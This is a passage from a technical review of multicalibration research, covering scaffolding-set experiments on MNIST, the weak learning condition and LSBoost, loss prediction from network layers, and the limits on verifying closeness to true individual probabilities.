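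Choosing a different p* would not make the remark correct either, because two-layer networks can approximate any p* that Theorem 20 covers. Eldan and Shamir assume, and prove for ReLU, that a two-layer network of modest width can approximate any function of one variable that has a bounded slope and is constant outside some interval. This is enough because Gaussian features are rarely far from zero. Theorem 30 is still a valid conditional result, but the paper gives no method for finding the ĥ it requires.

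Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, might find such a representation. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) proved that it can learn whether an input lies inside a ball, which also depends only on the input's length, if the network applies a second non-linear step at its output. But a network with that extra step already learns the target, so the cells can add little.

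### Two experiments with handwritten digits

The experiments use the layers of trained networks, which the theorems about ĥ do not cover. Burhanpurkar and colleagues took 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and set each image's true probability, p*, to its digit divided by ten. They drew each image's outcome at random from this probability, so an image of a 3 had a 30% chance of receiving the outcome 1. They trained networks on these outcomes and could measure the error because they knew p*. The paper shows the errors only in plots. For scale, if all ten digits were equally common, predicting the average, 0.45, for every image would give an error against p* of 0.0825.

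The first experiment tested whether a trained network's early layers contain enough information to compute p*. The researchers trained a six-layer network on the outcomes for 75 epochs, or passes through the data. They then froze all but the last two layers and retrained those two on the true probabilities for 50 epochs. The test error fell substantially, so the frozen layers contained information about p* that the original last layers had not used.

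It is less clear how much of this information came from training. "Scaffolding Sets" argues that the two retrained layers are too small to learn p* on their own, but it does not repeat the test with untrained frozen layers, which also pass on a good deal of information about an image. The retraining also used noise-free probabilities, which are unavailable in real applications. Low error after retraining does not show that p* varies smoothly enough with the frozen layer's output for small cells to work.

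The frozen layers in this experiment output 256 numbers, far too many for Algorithm 1. Dividing each of r numbers into B bands produces B^r cells, so even if one image per cell were enough, B could be at most n^{1/r}. For n = 50,000 and r = 256, this is about 1.04, but dividing a number at all requires at least two bands. With two bands per number and an average of at least one image per cell, 50,000 images allow a representation of at most 15 numbers.

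For the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave the network a layer of only four neurons just before the output. They divided each neuron's output into B bands, which made B⁴ cells, and predicted each test image's outcome as the average for the training images in its cell. These cell averages had lower error than the network for B from 2 to 6 according to the text, or from 2 to 7 according to the figure caption. With more bands, they began to overfit. The table shows why by giving the least error that sampling alone would cause if the cells held equal numbers of training images and the outcomes were newly drawn.

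| B | Cells | Training images per cell | Squared error from sampling, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 3,125 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 256 | 195 | 0.0008 |
| 6 | 1,296 | 39 | 0.0043 |
| 7 | 2,401 | 21 | 0.0079 |
| 9 | 6,561 | 7.6 | 0.0217 |

The paper reports 7.6 images per cell at B = 9, which is 50,000 divided by 6,561. This suggests that the experiment used all the training images both to build the cells and to compute the averages, without the split that the theory requires. The reuse probably hurt the method. A network that has partly memorised its training outcomes tends to place images in cells according to those outcomes, which makes the averages too extreme for new images. The test images were separate, so the measured improvement is still meaningful, but the experiment did not follow the procedure that the theorems cover.

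The result did not depend much on the network's depth. The researchers started with layers of 784, 512, 512, 256 and 4 neurons, added 1, 2, 3 or 20 more layers of 256 neurons, and trained five networks at each depth. The cell averages had similar test errors in every case.

The choice of p* made the task easier than most real ones. Because p* has only ten values, one for each digit, its level sets are the ten digits, and any representation that separates the digits is sufficient. In a medical problem, risk may vary continuously among patients with similar records.

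The network's own scores were also a weak baseline. In *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests with known probabilities and found that networks eventually memorise the outcomes and give scores close to 0 or 1. Stopping training early reduces the problem, but Burhanpurkar and colleagues do not mention doing so. Even with early stopping, simple corrections help. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, networks estimated a risk equal to a person's age divided by 100 from a photograph of the face. Platt scaling, which passes the network's score through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced the error against the true probability from 0.042 to 0.025.

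Dividing the network's final score into bands and averaging the outcomes in each would have been a more informative comparison. If that worked as well as the four-number layer, the gain would come from recalibrating the score rather than from the representation. The experiments also tested only the cell averages, not other predictors multicalibrated on the cells, and they included no demographic groups.

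They included no real outcomes either, although a comparison on real data does not require p*. For any predictor, on data that played no part in building it,

E[(p̂(X) − Y)²] = E[(p̂(X) − p*(X))²] + E[p*(X)(1 − p*(X))].

The left side, the Brier score, can be computed from predictions and outcomes alone, and the last term is the same for every predictor. The difference between two predictors' Brier scores therefore equals the difference between their errors against p*, even though neither error is known. Liu and colleagues used the Brier score to compare methods on cancer survival, rainfall and car crashes, and the same test could show whether cell averages improve on a network's predictions in those tasks.

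## What later research made of the question

In 2023, Globus-Harris and colleagues proved that calibration guarantees accuracy exactly when the checks can detect some of the variation in p* in every part of the population where p* varies. They credited Burhanpurkar and colleagues with first asking when this guarantee holds.

The theorem covers checks based on functions as well as groups. Let h be a function that gives each individual a number. A predictor passes the check for h if, for every score v,

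E[h(X)(Y − v) | p̂(X) = v] = 0.

When h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this is calibration on that group. A predictor is multicalibrated on a class H if it passes the check for every function in H. The theorem also assumes that if H contains a function h, it contains every rescaled and shifted version a·h + b, as the class of linear functions does.

The requirement on H is called the weak learning condition. For any subset of the population with positive probability, if p* predicts the outcomes there with a lower squared error than the best constant, then some function in H must also beat that constant, even if only slightly. Every predictor multicalibrated on H is as accurate as p* if and only if H meets this condition.

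In the four-group example, p* is 0.2 on A and B and 0.8 on C and D. Let h be 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 on A, B, C and D, and let H contain only the shifted and rescaled versions of h. No function in H is the indicator of a level set, because h differs between A and B. But any subset where p* varies includes people from A or B and people from C or D, and h is at least 0.8 higher for the latter. A linear function of h therefore predicts better than the best constant there. The constant score 0.5 also fails the check for h, since the average of h(Y − 0.5) is 0.135.

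The indicator of A with C fails the condition. The outcome is equally common inside and outside that set, so over the whole population no shifted or rescaled version beats the constant 0.5. The indicator beats the constant on some subsets, such as A with D, but the condition has to hold on all of them.

A single function h is enough if it ranks people in the same order as their true probabilities, even if its values are badly wrong.

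### Why the condition is exactly right

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose a predictor is multicalibrated on H but less accurate than p*. Then for some score v, p* predicts the outcomes of the people who score v better than v does. Since the predictor is calibrated, v is the average outcome of these people and therefore the best constant for them. By the condition, some h in H beats it. Averaging over the people who score v,

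E[(Y − v)² − (Y − h)²] = 2E[h(Y − v)] − E[(h − v)²].

The left side is positive because h beats v, so E[h(Y − v)] must be positive too. The predictor therefore fails the check for h, which contradicts the assumption.

The condition is necessary. If it fails on some subset S, one can build a predictor that gives everyone outside S their true probability and everyone in S the average outcome of S. This predictor is wrong on S, because p* varies there, but it passes every check. Its scores are exact outside S, and inside S its errors are not correlated with any h. If they were, adding a small multiple of h to the average would beat the best constant on S, which no function in H can do.

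Globus-Harris and colleagues describe the earlier level-set requirement as a "strong learning" assumption. The term comes from boosting, a family of methods that combine many weak models, each only slightly better than a trivial guess, into an accurate one. Indicators of level sets are much stronger than this, because multiplying each by its true probability and adding the results gives p* itself.

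The theorem identifies which classes work but not how to find a small one, and nobody can check its condition on real data because the condition refers to p*. The requirements also become much stricter when calibration is approximate. If a predictor uses m different scores and H meets the condition with a margin of γ, the error against p* is at most 3γ as long as the average squared violation of each check is at most γ³/(16m). For 100 scores and γ = 0.01, the error bound is 0.03, but it requires a typical violation of no more than 0.000025. Measuring one average of yes-or-no outcomes that precisely would take about 400 million people.

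A variant of the theorem replaces p* with a rich class C of known functions. If some function in H improves on the best constant wherever a function in C does, then a predictor multicalibrated on H is also multicalibrated on C, and its squared error is no larger than that of the best function in C. A simple class can therefore be used in place of a much richer one, which was part of the original hope for scaffolding sets. The result does not show that the predictor has reached p*.

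### LSBoost

The proof also suggests an algorithm, which Globus-Harris and colleagues call LSBoost. It starts from any predictor, rounded to a fixed grid of scores, and repeats these steps:

1. Sort people by their current score.
2. For each score, fit an ordinary regression from the class H to the outcomes of the people who have it.
3. Replace their scores with the regression's predictions, rounded to the grid.
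4. Stop when a round no longer lowers the squared error by more than a set tolerance.

In the four-group example, with h and a starting score of 0.5 for everyone, the first regression gives scores of about 0.17, 0.24, 0.76 and 0.83. This lowers the error against p* from 0.09 to about 0.001. Each group now has its own score, so the next round fits each group separately and gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

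For any class H, the result is approximately multicalibrated on the functions in H of bounded size. If H also meets the weak learning condition with margin γ, LSBoost stops within 2/γ² rounds with an error against p* of at most 2γ. For γ = 0.01, that means at most 20,000 rounds and an error of at most 0.02. Actual runs can be much shorter. Those plotted for census data stopped after 20 to 41 rounds.

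The researchers first tried LSBoost on a million points with two features each, labelled with the values of a known function. Using single-split trees, it approximately recovered a surface made of four cones after 199 rounds. On a hillier surface, it succeeded with several kinds of tree but not with linear regression. These labels contained no random noise, so the task was easier than learning probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes.

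The census experiment used data on 500,000 people to predict income, capped at $100,000, from ten features such as age, occupation and education. With single-question trees, LSBoost had lower squared error on new people than gradient boosting, a standard method, and much lower calibration error. With deeper trees, LSBoost overfitted and had higher squared error than gradient boosting, though it was still better calibrated. As with the Brier score, lower squared error on new data means lower error against the true expected values, so LSBoost's individual predictions with deeper trees were less accurate than gradient boosting's despite their better calibration.

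### Checks that read a network's layers

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) extends multicalibration in a way that is closer to the original construction. Its "representation-aware" version lets a check use an individual's score, features and some representation of the individual. The representation may be internal, such as the output of one of the predictor's layers, or external, such as another model's output or a doctor's notes.

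Scaffolding cells are a special case of this definition, where the check is a function equal to 1 when ĥ(x) falls in a given cell and the score is v, and 0 otherwise. (The 2025 definition weights each violation by the size of the group, while the 2021 definition does not.) The network computes an internal layer from the features, so using the layer adds no information and only means that the check doesn't have to include that computation. An external representation can add information that the features lack.

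The main result connects these checks with loss prediction, the task of estimating how large a predictor's error will be on each individual. A score p implies an estimate of its own squared loss, p(1 − p), which is correct if p is the true probability. The actual expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (p* − p)(1 − 2p).

Suppose everyone scores 0.3, but half of them have a true probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.5. The score implies a loss of 0.21 for everyone, while the actual expected losses are 0.13 and 0.29. A second model that can use the network's layer to tell the halves apart can predict the loss better than the score does, and so reveals two groups whose scores are wrong.

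Gollakota and colleagues prove that this works in both directions. A loss predictor's advantage is how much lower its squared error is than that of the score's own estimate. The largest advantage in a class of loss predictors is at most twice the worst violation of a corresponding set of checks, and that violation is at most the square root of the largest advantage in a slightly bigger class. Anyone can therefore use ordinary regression software to search for miscalibrated groups inside a layer. If the search finds any, the layer contains information about p* that the network's final score does not use.

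The method has a blind spot at p = 0.5, where 1 − 2p is zero. The squared loss there is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so predicting the loss cannot reveal that 0.5 is wrong for everyone in the four-group example. The remedy is to use several loss functions with different blind spots.

The experiments used data on credit defaults and bank marketing. The loss predictors saw only the features and the score, so the experiments did not test internal layers. Loss predictors had a larger advantage over models with worse calibration on their worst group, and almost none over models that were well calibrated to begin with.

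### Calibration on groups in practice

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each data set from features, metadata or particular words, so they did not test groups derived from a learned representation.

Multicalibration algorithms did little to improve worst-group calibration in simple neural networks trained in the usual way on tabular data. The algorithms helped more on images and text, where data were plentiful, but were sensitive to their settings and prone to overfitting. Older methods that adjust only the overall score, such as Platt scaling, sometimes did nearly as well.

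The study also gives a practical reason to split the data. A network usually fits its training examples so closely that it is already nearly multicalibrated on them, so an algorithm that reuses those examples has little to correct.

Hansen and colleagues point to related work by Detommaso and colleagues (2024), who used multicalibration to make language models' confidence scores more reliable. Detommaso's team formed some of their groups by clustering embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. These clusters resemble scaffolding cells, but the team did not aim to guarantee closeness to p*.

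### Whether anyone can detect success

Burhanpurkar and colleagues concede that nobody can generally detect whether a scaffolding construction has succeeded, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose no two people share a record. In one world, everyone's true probability is 0.5. In another, a fair coin toss has settled each person's outcome in advance, so every true probability is 0 or 1. Samples from the two worlds are indistinguishable, but predicting 0.5 for everyone is perfect in the first and badly wrong in the second.

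Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, adopt the axiom that no computation on finitely many samples can determine whether uncertainty really exists. The data therefore cannot justify excluding a world in which every outcome is already settled. Assumption 6 of the scaffolding paper does exclude it, because in that world p* jumps between 0 and 1 among people with almost identical representations.

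*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows a related limit on confidence intervals for an individual's true probability. If the intervals must be valid for any distribution of the data, and no exact record has a positive probability of recurring, their width has a lower bound that does not shrink as the sample grows. No procedure for constructing such intervals can take advantage of a p* that happens to be simple. Assuming a particular form for p* can give narrower intervals, but their validity then depends on that assumption.

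It is easier to detect that scores are wrong than to confirm that they are right. If the scores are miscalibrated on any sizeable group, they differ from p*. Comparing predictors built from two representations can also reveal errors, and the comparison requires no outcomes. The average squared difference between the two predictors is at most twice the sum of their average squared errors against p*, so if that difference is 0.04, at least one predictor has an error of 0.01 or more.

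When two models disagree on a large group, outcomes can show which one to correct. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that two parties who agree on the data cannot "agree to disagree" about individual probabilities. Suppose that on some large group one model's scores average 0.6, the other's average 0.4, and 45 percent of the members have the outcome. The higher model is off by 0.15, and lowering its scores on the group by that amount brings it closer to p*, as in the 2017 algorithm. Repeated corrections leave the two models in near agreement on almost everyone. Roth and colleagues conclude that individual probabilities are unknowable but "contestable".

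Two models can agree and still both be wrong. If both score everyone at 0.5 in the four-group example, there is no disagreement for the process to correct. It needs another model whose predictions differ where theirs are wrong, just as multicalibration needs the right sets.

Even if the construction fails, the predictions remain calibrated on any named demographic groups added to the collection, and anyone with enough new data can check this. But the 2017 algorithm already guaranteed that calibration without scaffolding, and the guarantee does not ensure accurate predictions for individuals.

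### Dwork's work after 2021

Dwork's later papers mostly aim for outcome indistinguishability rather than closeness to p*. None of them focuses mainly on constructing scaffolding sets.

The closest later work is *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023), by three of the four original authors. *HappyMap* generalises multicalibration by replacing the difference between score and outcome with other quantities. For example, to predict a lower limit that 90 percent of outcomes should exceed, it uses a quantity that equals 0.1 when the outcome is above the limit and −0.9 when it is below. If this quantity averages near zero in every group, the limit holds about 90 percent of the time in each group. The paper applies the same idea to missing data and to populations that differ from the one in the training data.

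One part of *HappyMap* does pursue closeness to p*. For any predictor f,

E[(f(X) − p*(X))(f(X) − Y)] = E[(f(X) − p*(X))²].

A check that used f − p* as its function would measure the error against p* directly. Since p* is unknown, Deng and colleagues use f − p for every p in a large class that, "it is hoped", contains a good approximation to p*. This replaces the assumption that the representation is good with the assumption that the class contains such an approximation, and neither can be confirmed from the data.

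In *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, Dwork and colleagues want to predict people's chances in a fairer world, described by a transformation of p*. They ask only for predictions indistinguishable from the transformed probabilities, and do not use closeness even to state the goal. They prove that this is possible exactly when the transformation gives nearly the same averages over large groups whether the true probabilities are fractions or settled zeros and ones. Raising everyone's probability by 0.2, with a cap at 1, fails the test. If everyone starts at 0.5, the new average is 0.7, but if half start at 0 and half at 1, it is 0.6.

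In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the link between multicalibration and indistinguishability to form a new definition. It requires real and simulated outcomes, each combined with the person's score and group membership, to have nearly the same distribution. They also derive a lower bound showing that a predictor cannot, in general, be simpler than the tests it has to pass.

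In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) get around limits of this kind by letting the permitted size of the tests depend on the function being simulated. They prove that for any yes-or-no function, some program of size s produces outcomes that no test of size up to s¹⁰⁰ can distinguish from the real ones with an advantage above 0.1. The bound on s is polynomial in the input length, but the exponent may be as large as 10³⁰⁰. The result holds even for functions that no program of that size can approximate accurately.

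In their follow-up, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026), Dwork and Tankala again divide a population into cells, this time to study which properties of an unknown yes-or-no function a small program can test from a few examples. They show that these are essentially the properties that depend only on the function's averages over the cells of some easily computed partition. The partition depends on the property. The averages need not determine individual values, since two functions can both average one half in every cell and disagree about every individual.
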